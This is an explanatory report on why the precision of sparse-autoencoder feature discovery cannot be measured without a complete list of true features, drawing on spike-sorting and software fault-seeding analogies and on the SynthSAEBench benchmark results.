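# The ground-truth problem in validating interpretability methods: why precision cannot be measured when the true feature list is unknown

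## Features, superposition and the two meanings of precision

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Much of it relies on feature-discovery methods, which take a network's internal signals and return a list of the properties that the network seems to represent, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Most of the evidence about these methods concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One SAE trained on the internal signals of GPT-4 has a list of 16 million entries, according to the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

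The ground-truth problem is that nobody has a correct list of a model's features to compare a method's output with. Researchers can plant a feature and check whether the method finds it. This shows them something about what the method misses, but much less about whether the other features it reports are real. One term needed to state the problem exactly, "precision", has two meanings in the literature that are easy to confuse.

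### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of $n$ numbers is a vector, which is an arrow in a space of $n$ dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model used in many SAE experiments, the vector for each word or word fragment has 2,304 entries.

It would be convenient if each entry stood for one property. Mostly it doesn't. Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the space instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work adopts, in which each feature has its own direction and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,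 write it as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. On any one input nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. If a French sentence mentions a dog, $x$ might be three units of the "French" direction plus two of the "dog" direction, with nothing from the thousands of others.

The equation does not define a feature, and Elhage and colleagues did not settle the question. If any function of the input counts, then so does "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. Counting only properties that humans understand would exclude any that a network has learned but we have not yet discovered. They worked with a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.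 Some researchers doubt that a trained model has one true list of features, but we assume for now that it does.

### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Networks with $n$ dimensions appear to represent more than $n$ features, and a worked example from Shi and colleagues shows how they could.

Suppose a layer has a single number, $h$, to represent two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each either present (1) or absent (0), and sets $h = a_1 - a_2$. The ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in neural networks, keeps a positive number and returns zero otherwise. Applying it to $h$ reads back the first feature, and applying it to $-h$ reads back the second. This works perfectly if at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel, so $h$ is zero and both read as absent.

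This failure matters less when the features are rarer. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, the failure happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, and the readout captures $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance. At $p = 1\%$, the readout fails on one input in 10,000 and captures about 99% of the variance. A linear readout without the ReLU captures at most 50% of the variance, however rare the features are.

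In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small trained networks. When features were usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

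The price is interference. Reading feature $i$ means taking the dot product of $x$ with $f_i$, and if all the directions have length one, the result is

$$f_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The sum on the right is a false signal from every other feature that is present and overlaps with $f_i$. The artificial benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) packs 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions, and a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. At that overlap, a neighbour present at strength 4 shifts the readout by 0.6 even when the feature itself is absent. Sparsity keeps such collisions infrequent, and a threshold can filter out the small ones.

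### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to run the sum backwards. It receives a large number of activation vectors and no labels, and has to supply both the directions and the strengths. Each vector passes through these steps:

1. The encoder computes one number per latent (a latent is one unit of the SAE) by taking the dot product of $x$ with that latent's encoder weights and adding a bias.
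2. A sparsity rule sets most of those numbers to zero. The latents left above zero "fire", with values $z_j$.
3. The decoder multiplies each $z_j$ by that latent's direction $d_j$ and adds everything up, along with a constant, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(z)$, where $S$ is a penalty on having too much active and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

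The directions $d_j$ make up the dictionary and are the SAE's candidates for the true $f_j$. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension.

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity or in what they have to reconstruct:

- **L1** SAEs penalise the sum of the latent values, which has the side effect of shrinking the correct values too.
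- **TopK** SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest values on each input.
- **BatchTopK** SAEs apply that quota to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and zero out anything below it.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones (the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on) and require each to reconstruct the input alone, which pushes general features to the front.

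Two numbers describe almost every trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

Neither number is computed from the true features, and neither is the loss. Good reconstruction from few latents does not guarantee that the dictionary has learned the right directions, though that is the hope. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained a BatchTopK SAE that reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found only 3 of them. A TopK SAE trained on the same data found 99.9% of the directions, so recovering them was possible.

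### Recall, precision and what counts as a match

If the true feature list were known, we could measure a dictionary's recall and precision. Recall, which many papers call recovery, is the share of true features that the dictionary contains. Dictionary precision is the share of the dictionary's directions that match a true feature.

Dictionary precision and recall can differ widely. To calibrate the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an ideal SAE for the 16,384-feature benchmark. Its 4,096 directions are exact copies of the first 4,096 true ones, so its dictionary precision is 100% and its recall is 25%.

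Trained SAEs never recover the true features exactly, so researchers have to decide what counts as a match. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. One approach is to set a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues count a true feature as found if its closest latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8, while *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) requires at least 0.90. Both thresholds are far above chance in a high-dimensional space. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 true features.

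The alternative is to pair latents with true features one to one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and researchers report the mean similarity across the pairs as the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) brought this measure into SAE research in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used it in *Position* to compare learned dictionaries with true ones, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted it from them.

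An average similarity and a pass rate can give different impressions of the same dictionary. In one setting of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, with 512 latents and 256 true features, the median feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.71, but only 3.6% of the features passed the 0.90 threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating published recovery percentages as measurements of the same rate, since the studies differ in their matching rules as well as their data.

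MCC can also be high when precision is low, because its formula divides by the number of latents or the number of true features, whichever is smaller. A dictionary that contains every true direction plus an equal number of random ones scores a perfect 1.0, because the true directions use up all the pairings and the random ones are left out of the score. When the dictionary is narrower than the true list, the score includes every latent but leaves out the missing features, so Chanin's ideal SAE also scores 1.0 with three quarters of the features absent.

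### Two meanings of precision

So far this section has discussed the direction of a latent, but a latent also fires on some inputs and not others. Firing precision is the share of a latent's firings on which its matched feature is present. Researchers measure it for each latent and then average over many latents.

A dictionary can score high on one kind of precision and low on the other. Suppose a layer has two true features, "red" and "square", whose directions are at right angles, and each is present on a tenth of inputs. Dictionary A has two latents that point exactly along the two features, but their encoder biases are so high that both fire on every input. Its dictionary precision is 100% and its firing precision is 10%. Dictionary B has one latent, which points halfway between the two directions and fires only on red squares. Its cosine with each feature is 0.71, so with a matching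 threshold of 0.8 its dictionary precision is zero. Its firing precision is 100% whichever feature it is paired with, because both are present every time it fires.

Training pushes SAEs towards mixtures like those in Dictionary B because, as Shi and colleagues point out, one latent for a combination uses less of the sparsity budget than two latents for its parts.

The "precision" reported in papers on SAEs is usually firing precision. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with its nearest true feature, without requiring a minimum similarity, and score it as a detector of that feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured how well single latents detect the first letter of a word, using SAEs trained on a real language model. In the board-game experiments that Shi and colleagues review, researchers select latents whose precision for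 some property of the board is at least 0.95. Firing precision is reported more often because it requires the truth about only one property at a time, which a researcher can often label, whereas dictionary precision requires the whole list of true features.

The two also respond differently to the choice of L0. On the 16,384-feature benchmark, Chanin trained SAEs of five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 rose, the match between directions held steady or improved slightly, but the firing score fell throughout for four of the five architectures because latents increasingly fired when their feature was absent. The firing score is an F1 that combines firing precision with recall, the share of a feature's appearances on which the latent fires. *A is for Absorption* reports a related pattern in the real model. First-letter latents in SAEs with low L0 tended to be seldom wrong but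 miss many cases, while those in SAEs with high L0 tended to miss fewer cases but be wrong more often.

The encoder causes part of the problem. O'Neill and colleagues proved that a standard SAE encoder, which applies one linear step and then a simple nonlinearity, cannot recover every sparse combination of features, even where recovery is mathematically possible. An SAE can also have a perfect dictionary and still get the firing wrong. When they gave SAEs the true dictionary and left only the firing to learn, a slightly deeper encoder matched the true strengths nearly 10% better than the standard one.

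Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found an extreme case of this in a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features had a latent at cosine 0.90 or better that never fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, only 2 did. Some of these cases occur because two features point in opposite directions, as in the worked example above. Bal ignores the sign of the cosine, as MCC often does, so one latent can match both features while firing for only one.

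From here on, "precision" without a qualifier means dictionary precision. Bal reports a "recovery precision" of 1.00 for the best SAEs in that toy setting, but this figure is a recall, the share of the 22 stored features that have a match. At most 22 of the dictionary's 128 latents are needed for a score of 1.00, and the score would be the same whatever the other 106 were.

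## Why a planted feature measures recall but not precision

Suppose a researcher plants 50 features in a model, trains an SAE on the model's activations and gets a dictionary of 1,000 directions. She finds matches for 40 of the planted features, so recall on them is 80%. The other 960 directions match nothing she planted. Some may be native features, which the model learned on its own and nobody has labelled. The rest are artefacts of the SAE. She cannot tell which are which, so she cannot calculate precision. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes this lack of a reliable ground truth as a persistent bottleneck for the field and proposes a language model with known internal units as a remedy.

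### Bounds on precision

Write $D$ for the number of directions in the dictionary, $P$ for the number of planted features and $h$ for the number of planted features found. Let $R$ be the number of native features, of which the dictionary contains $n$. To keep the counting simple, assume that each feature found has exactly one matching direction. Then

$$\text{recall on planted features} = \frac{h}{P}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{h+n}{D}.$$

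The researcher chose $D$ and $P$, and she counted $h$. She cannot count $n$ without a list of the model's native features, which is what she hoped to get from the SAE. She can still calculate recall on the planted features because it doesn't involve $n$, but she cannot calculate precision, which does.

She can still calculate a range. The number of native features found is at least zero and at most $D-h$, the number of unmatched directions, so

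$$\frac{h}{D} \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; 1,$$

which is 4% to 100% in the example. An evaluation script that counts every unmatched direction as false will report the 4%. That figure is a correct lower bound but a bad estimate, since it equals the true precision only if the SAE found none of the features that the model learned in training.

If other tests show that $f$ of the $D$ directions are false, precision is at most $1 - f/D$. Showing that 300 of the 1,000 directions are false would lower the upper bound to 70% and leave the lower bound at 4%.

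Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, did this arithmetic for 69 artificial errors that a program had planted in synthetic Japanese care notes. Human reviewers had confirmed 22 as errors, rejected 9 and not yet looked at 38. The share confirmed would be 31.9% if they rejected all 38 and 87.0% if they accepted all 38. This range comes from counting the missing reviews each way, and Chang and Zhu point out that it is not a confidence interval. Nothing in the data makes the middle more likely than the ends. They also recommend reporting a precision or recall score as "not identifiable", rather than as zero or one, when the records behind it don't exist.

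Planting more features does not make precision measurable. Suppose a researcher plants 500 features and finds 400 of them in a dictionary of 1,000 directions. The lower bound on precision rises to 40%, but only because planted features now fill more of the dictionary. Anywhere from none to all of the other 600 directions could be real, and those are the directions that would tell her something new about the model.

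### How much depends on the native features

Even if the researcher assumes that the SAE finds native features at the same rate as planted ones, she can't calculate $n$. In the example, this assumption gives $n = 0.8R$, but she doesn't know $R$. Every row of the following table fits her observations ($D = 1{,}000$, $P = 50$, $h = 40$) equally well.

| Native features in the model ($R$) | Share of them found | Native features found ($n$) | Precision |
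|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 4% |
| 200 | 80% | 160 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 84% |
| 1,200 | 80% | 960 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 12% |

If the model has 200 native features, four fifths of the dictionary is spurious, but if it has 1,000, most of the dictionary is real. A researcher would see the same 40 matches in both cases and couldn't distinguish the cases by examining those matches more closely.

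Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold that a language model always has more true features than the SAEs trained on it have latents. If they are right, every direction in an SAE's dictionary could be a real native feature, so high precision is possible. But an SAE trained on a model with a million features can still return a thousand false directions. To get a single figure for precision, a researcher has to assume something about the native features or the false directions, and the figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

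### When the list is complete

Since $n$ cannot exceed $R$, the ceiling on precision is really $(h+R)/D$ whenever that is below 1. The floor and the ceiling meet if $R = 0$, that is, if the model has no features beyond the ones on the researcher's list. Every unmatched direction is then false, and precision is exactly $h/D$. (They also meet in the trivial case where every direction matches a planted feature, so that nothing is left to explain.)

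In practice, a complete list of features is available only when somebody built everything in the data. Korznikov and colleagues did this with synthetic data. Their SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were true features, so recall equals precision if each feature found has one matching latent. On that assumption, precision was about 0.1% for the BatchTopK SAE and 99.9% for the TopK SAE.

Neuroscientists meet the same problem in spike sorting. An electrode in brain tissue picks up the electrical spikes of many neurons at once, and a program called a spike sorter tries to separate the mixture into "units", each of which is supposed to be one neuron. Like an SAE, the sorter returns a list of candidates without labels. Researchers test sorters on several kinds of recording:

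- In a **paired** recording, another electrode records one neuron directly, so the researchers know when that neuron fired and nothing certain about its neighbours.
- In a **hybrid** recording, they add artificial spikes to a real recording, which is the equivalent of planting a feature.
- In a **simulated** recording, they generate the activity of every neuron.

In *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) ran ten sorters on 650 recordings. For each known neuron, their benchmark scored only the best-matching unit. They acknowledged that this did not penalize a sorter for returning many spurious units, and that simulations could reveal this fault but paired recordings could not. For one sorter, KiloSort, spurious units were usually inevitable because the user sets the number of units in advance, as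 researchers do with the width of an SAE.

In *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020) counted the spurious units in a simulation of 250 neurons. The sorter Kilosort2 detected 245 of the neurons well, a recall of 98% and the best of the six sorters they tried. But it returned 415 units, so its precision was only 59%. Of the other units, 147 corresponded to no neuron and 21 were redundant copies. Kilosort2's automatic clean-up step, which discards suspicious units, still left 93 false ones. Another sorter, Tridesclous, returned only 189 units, very few of them false or redundant.

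Anyone who ranked these sorters by recall would choose Kilosort2 and never learn about the 147. If Buccino and colleagues had known only one of the 250 neurons, as in a paired recording, Kilosort2 would very probably have found it, and they could have concluded only that its precision was between 0.2% and 100%.

The six sorters also returned between 187 and 628 units from a real mouse-brain recording, for which there was no list of true neurons. Kilosort2 returned 446, and two experts who checked these by hand both rejected 174 of them. If the experts were right, the ceiling $1 - f/D$ is $1 - 174/446$, so at most 61% of Kilosort2's units were real neurons.

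The SpikeInterface developers built the distinction into their software. According to its *Comparison module*, users should turn on the "exhaustive_gt" option when they know exactly how many true units there are, as with synthetic data. In *Spampinato mice retina mea252ch pair recording*, their analysis of real recordings from mouse retina, the developers turn the option off and explain in a comment that they know only one true unit. A similar option would be useful in SAE research.

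### Error seeding in software

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed that software engineers add known bugs to a program before testing it. Testers look for the planted and real bugs together, and the share of planted bugs they catch is an estimate of the share of real bugs they catch. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, derived maximum likelihood estimates and confidence limits for the method.

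A teaching example in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* has testers plant 100 faults and find 73 of them, along with 219 real faults. If they have also found 73% of the real faults, the program had $219 / 0.73 = 300$ real faults to begin with, and 81 remain. In the symbols above,

$$R \approx n \cdot \frac{P}{h}.$$

This method lets the testers estimate $R$ because they know that $n = 219$. They can confirm each suspected bug by running the program on the offending input and watching it crash, or by having a programmer read the line and see the mistake. $R$ is then the only unknown in the formula. The SAE researcher also needs $R$, but she doesn't know $n$ either, so the formula only gives her the relationship between the two.

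Even when error seeding works as intended, testers learn their precision from checking their reports, not from the planted bugs. Suppose they file 584 reports and find that 292 are faults (the 73 planted ones and the 219 real ones). Their precision is 50%. The planted bugs help them estimate how many faults they missed, and therefore their recall.

To confirm a native feature, as a tester would confirm a bug, researchers usually look at the inputs on which a latent fires and describe what they have in common. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the typical size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 latents, while studies that rely on manual inspection often cover around a hundred. Language models write and grade the descriptions for the rest. Kim and colleagues call the resulting scores surrogate signals, and note that different scores can disagree about the same description.

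Even a description that perfectly predicts when a latent fires would not confirm that the latent is one of the model's own units, because a latent can fire on a recognisable set of inputs without being one. Shi and colleagues make this point about scores for descriptions. They make a similar point about editing experiments, in which researchers change a latent's value and observe the model's behaviour. Such an edit can have the intended effect even if the latent is not a unit of the model.

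### Whether planted features resemble native ones

Mills's method also assumes that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. If planted features are easier or harder to find than native ones, $h/P$ measures recall only on the planted features, so even recall on the native features remains unknown.

In software the assumption can fail badly. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) used more than 80 years of processor time to test eight fuzzers, which are programs that feed altered inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs injected into 16 programs, or about 85%, but none of the 50 publicly reported real bugs that were also in the collection. Mills's formula would therefore estimate the number of real bugs at zero.

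Bundt and colleagues think the location of the injected bugs explains this. An injection tool typically runs the program on a sample input and inserts bugs in the code that ran, so that it can guarantee some input will trigger them. Fuzzers mostly test the same code. Many injected bugs were also easy to trigger because a few bytes of the input only had to equal a fixed number. Newer versions of the main tool use conditions that are harder to meet, which made the injected bugs harder to find, but still significantly easier than real ones.

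The error can also go the other way. In *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005), faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by making small automatic changes to the code were similar to real ones. The bias depends on the planting method, so there is no standard correction.

The same is probably true of features. Whoever plants a feature decides how often it appears, how strong it is and how much it overlaps with others, and at least its frequency strongly affects whether an SAE recovers it. In a second version of their synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others. Two of the SAE architectures then found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A researcher who plants a common feature in a language model may therefore measure excellent recall for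 an SAE that misses most of the rarer native features. The last row of the table shows how this could affect precision. With 1,000 native features, cutting the rate at which the SAE finds them from 80% to 8% lowers precision from 84% to 12%, while the number of planted matches stays at 40. A feature planted very weakly, or very close to a stronger native feature, could instead lead the researcher to underestimate how many native features the SAE finds.

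Making the artificial material more realistic should help, but it is hard to know when it is realistic enough. Some of the simulated recordings in Magland and colleagues' collection model the shapes and connections of individual neurons, yet the sorters made different mistakes on them than on the paired recordings. In the paired recordings, the share of a unit's spikes that were correct (the counterpart of firing precision) was generally much lower than the share of the neuron's spikes that the sorter detected. In the simulations it was often higher. Magland and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings.

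### Truth about the data and truth about the model

This report has so far used "true feature" in one sense, but a planting experiment can establish two kinds of truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates truth about the process that generated the data from truth about what influences the model. The paper covers methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction.

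Imagine a set of artificial bird pictures in which the species depends on both the beak and the wings, and a classifier that has learned to look only at the wings. An explanation that highlights the beak is right about the birds and wrong about the classifier. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the classifier as their standard, even if it relies on a spurious correlation. To find out what influences it, they remove one part of the input and record how much the output changes:

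$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on the input $x$, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input with part $S_j$ removed or altered.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues know the parts of the picture in advance, so they have a complete list and can remove each part in turn. Researchers who study internal features lack this advantage because they have to discover the parts with an SAE before they can remove them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' method also needs artificial data, because removing a wing from a photograph means putting something in its place, and the result may look unlike anything in the model's training data.

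Where a researcher plants a feature determines whether it provides ground truth about the data or about the model. If she adds an unusual phrase to some of the training texts, the phrase is a property of the data, but the model may not learn to represent it. The activations would then contain nothing for an SAE to find, and the researcher would count a miss even though the SAE had made no mistake. Lists of properties that researchers draw up themselves have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues warn that such a list can include concepts the model barely encodes and omit features it has.

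Planting a direction in the activations themselves removes this doubt, since the feature is certain to be there. But it doesn't show that anything uses the feature. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a program generates the activations by picking features at random and adding up their directions, and no network processes the result. Their complete list therefore covers only what went into the vectors.

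The same gap exists for native features, because a network may represent a property without using it. Bal argues that recovering a plausible decomposition of a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, and that only an intervention can distinguish the two. A dictionary can therefore have two precisions even if we know everything about the model. Suppose that 840 of the 1,000 directions match properties the model represents, and that 500 of those 840 match properties that affect its output. Precision is 84% if a true feature only has to be represented, and 50% if the model also has to use it.

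## The case for testing on fully synthetic activations

The simplest way to get a complete list of features is to invent them all. A researcher picks the directions, decides when each one appears, adds them up and gives the SAE only the resulting vectors. Because the vectors contain no other features, she can calculate both recall and precision. Researchers who favour this approach accept artificial data because they would rather know exactly how a method fails on it than guess how well the method does on a real model.

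In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) generated vectors in 256 dimensions from 512 random directions, trained two SAEs with 512 latents each, and compared the two dictionaries with each other and with the true features. Directions that appeared in both dictionaries tended to be closer to a true feature (the correlation was 0.625). But about 15 latents in each SAE closely resembled latents in the other SAE and did not resemble any true feature. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher might well have taken this agreement as evidence that the latents were real. Marks and colleagues could see that they were false because they had the complete list of true features. These latents seldom fired, and the researchers got rid of them by restarting training whenever too many latents were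 inactive early on.

### From toy models to a benchmark

The approach goes back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial inputs. They knew which features went in, and the networks were small enough to read each feature's direction from the weights. They were studying how networks pack features together rather than testing a discovery method, and they thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

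Later that year Sharkey and others at the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report on whether an SAE could recover such features. They generated data from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, made some features more common than others, and made some tend to appear together. Then they trained an SAE with an L1 penalty. They had thought it might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions, and were slightly surprised when it recovered the true ones. Their measure of success was the mean max cosine similarity,

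$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j),$$

which takes the closest dictionary direction $d_j$ to each of the $m$ true features $f_i$ and averages the similarities. It was high for a range of L1 penalties spanning almost a factor of ten, and for dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true list.

A dictionary eight times too large has at least seven surplus directions for every true feature. These must be duplicates, latents that never fire, or false features. MMCS ignores them all because it uses only the best match for each true feature, and Conjecture acknowledged that it fails to account for redundant copies. The main score of this early SAE experiment therefore measured recall and not precision, even though the experiment had everything needed to calculate precision.

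The Conjecture researchers also used the artificial data to look for signs of success that don't require the true feature list, such as whether SAEs of different sizes learn the same directions. When they checked for these signs in a small language model, the results looked too different from those on the artificial data for them to tell whether they had found the model's features.

Many later SAE papers included an artificial dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that these datasets were too small (some had fewer than ten features) and too unrealistic, and that results from different papers could not be compared. They built SynthSAEBench as a large, fixed alternative that anyone can train an SAE on.

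### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

The benchmark combines three kinds of features that earlier work found difficult for SAEs: those that overlap, those that tend to appear together, and those that are special cases of others. A program sets the directions and frequencies once, then repeats the remaining steps to build each activation.

1. **Directions.** The program draws 16,384 random directions of length one in 768 dimensions and adjusts them for 100 steps to reduce their overlap. These are the true features.
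2. **Frequencies.** Feature $i$ gets a firing probability $p_i$ that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{i}$, a Zipfian curve like those that describe word frequencies. The most common feature has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
3. **Correlated firing.** The program draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a normal distribution, and the feature fires if $g_i$ exceeds the threshold $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest. The numbers are slightly correlated across features, so some features fire together more often than chance would produce.
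4. **Parents and children.** Two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 family trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, four children below it, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one sibling can fire at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The program raises the children's initial probabilities to make up for the firings that these rules remove.
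5. **Magnitudes.** Each feature that fires gets a strength $c_i = \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The average $\mu_i$ runs from 5 for common features to 4 for rare ones. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
6. **Summation.** The activation is $x = b + \sum_i c_i f_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector.

On average, 34 features fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the settings so that the vectors have about the same length as those in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The program can produce 300,000 activations a second, and training an SAE on the recommended 200 million takes 15 to 20 minutes on one processor.

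### Why the SAEs are too narrow

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, because they believe real SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has features.

On an average input, 34 features are active, and about 25 of them are among the 4,096 most common. An SAE with one perfect latent for each of those 4,096 would still have to reconstruct the other nine or so active features with no latents for them. It can reduce its loss by tilting its latents towards mixtures of several features, so training pushes it away from the true directions.

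Chanin estimated the size of this effect in a comment on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), his post about automated work on the benchmark. He used the true feature strengths in place of an encoder's output and trained only a decoder, with 4,096 directions, to reconstruct the data. The decoder reached an MCC (the average similarity between paired latents and true features) of about 0.87. A method that trains for reconstruction at this width may therefore be unable to reach 1.0, even with a perfect encoder.

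One objection is that the benchmark partly measures the shortage of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that they want SAE designers to solve this problem, since real SAEs face it too. Their reply is reasonable if language models have far more features than SAEs have latents, but nobody can check that without the true feature list.

### What the scores measure

For each SAE, the benchmark software reports explained variance, MCC, L0 and the number of latents that never fire. It also reports precision, recall and F1, but these measure how accurately latents fire, so an F1 of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench doesn't mean that 88% of the latents correspond to real features.

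None of the published scores is dictionary precision, although it would be easy to calculate from the complete list of true features. MCC cannot replace it, because an average doesn't show how many latents pass a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, an MCC of 0.79 could mean that every latent narrowly fails, or that half the latents match a true feature exactly and the other half match poorly.

A high uniqueness score does not show that a dictionary's latents match true features. To compute the score, the software assigns each latent to its nearest true feature, counts the distinct features assigned, and divides by the number of latents. It requires no minimum similarity, so a useless latent still counts if no other latent has the same nearest feature. A dictionary of 4,096 random directions would score about 0.88, because 4,096 random picks from 16,384 features seldom coincide. Two of the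 five architectures in the published results score 0.90 or less.

### Which SAEs do best

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and L1 SAEs, along with a fifth kind based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. A matching-pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, finds the best fit to what is left, and continues until it has used its quota. With an L0 of 25, the results were:

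| Architecture | Firing F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, while matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the worst firing score. Choosing among these five by explained variance would therefore select the matching-pursuit SAE, whose latents are the least reliable detectors. On a language model, explained variance is easy to measure but the other three columns are unavailable, which strongly supports testing on data with a known feature list.

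The size of Matryoshka's lead depends on L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 to 20, the F1 of BatchTopK and JumpReLU rose to 0.82, while Matryoshka's fell slightly to 0.86. This fits their general finding that a higher L0 raises firing recall and lowers firing precision. A comparison at a single L0 can make one architecture look much better than another when part of the gap comes from the choice of L0.

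Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the comparison with different correlations, frequencies and magnitudes, and with deeper feature hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs usually still had the best latents, and matching pursuit usually still had the best reconstruction. The one exception was that the older L1 SAEs had the highest MCC when the strength of each feature varied a lot from one input to the next. The researchers don't know why.

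The differences between architectures are also much larger than the noise. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of each F1 score in the table was below 0.005. Comparisons on real models are much less clear. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three times each, and only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

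Later work has beaten the 0.88. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 propose and run experiments on the benchmark in a loop. With some guidance from him, Claude raised F1 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, and raised MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, taken from a 2010 paper on sparse coding, has the encoder refine its first estimate over several steps. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from a similar effort.

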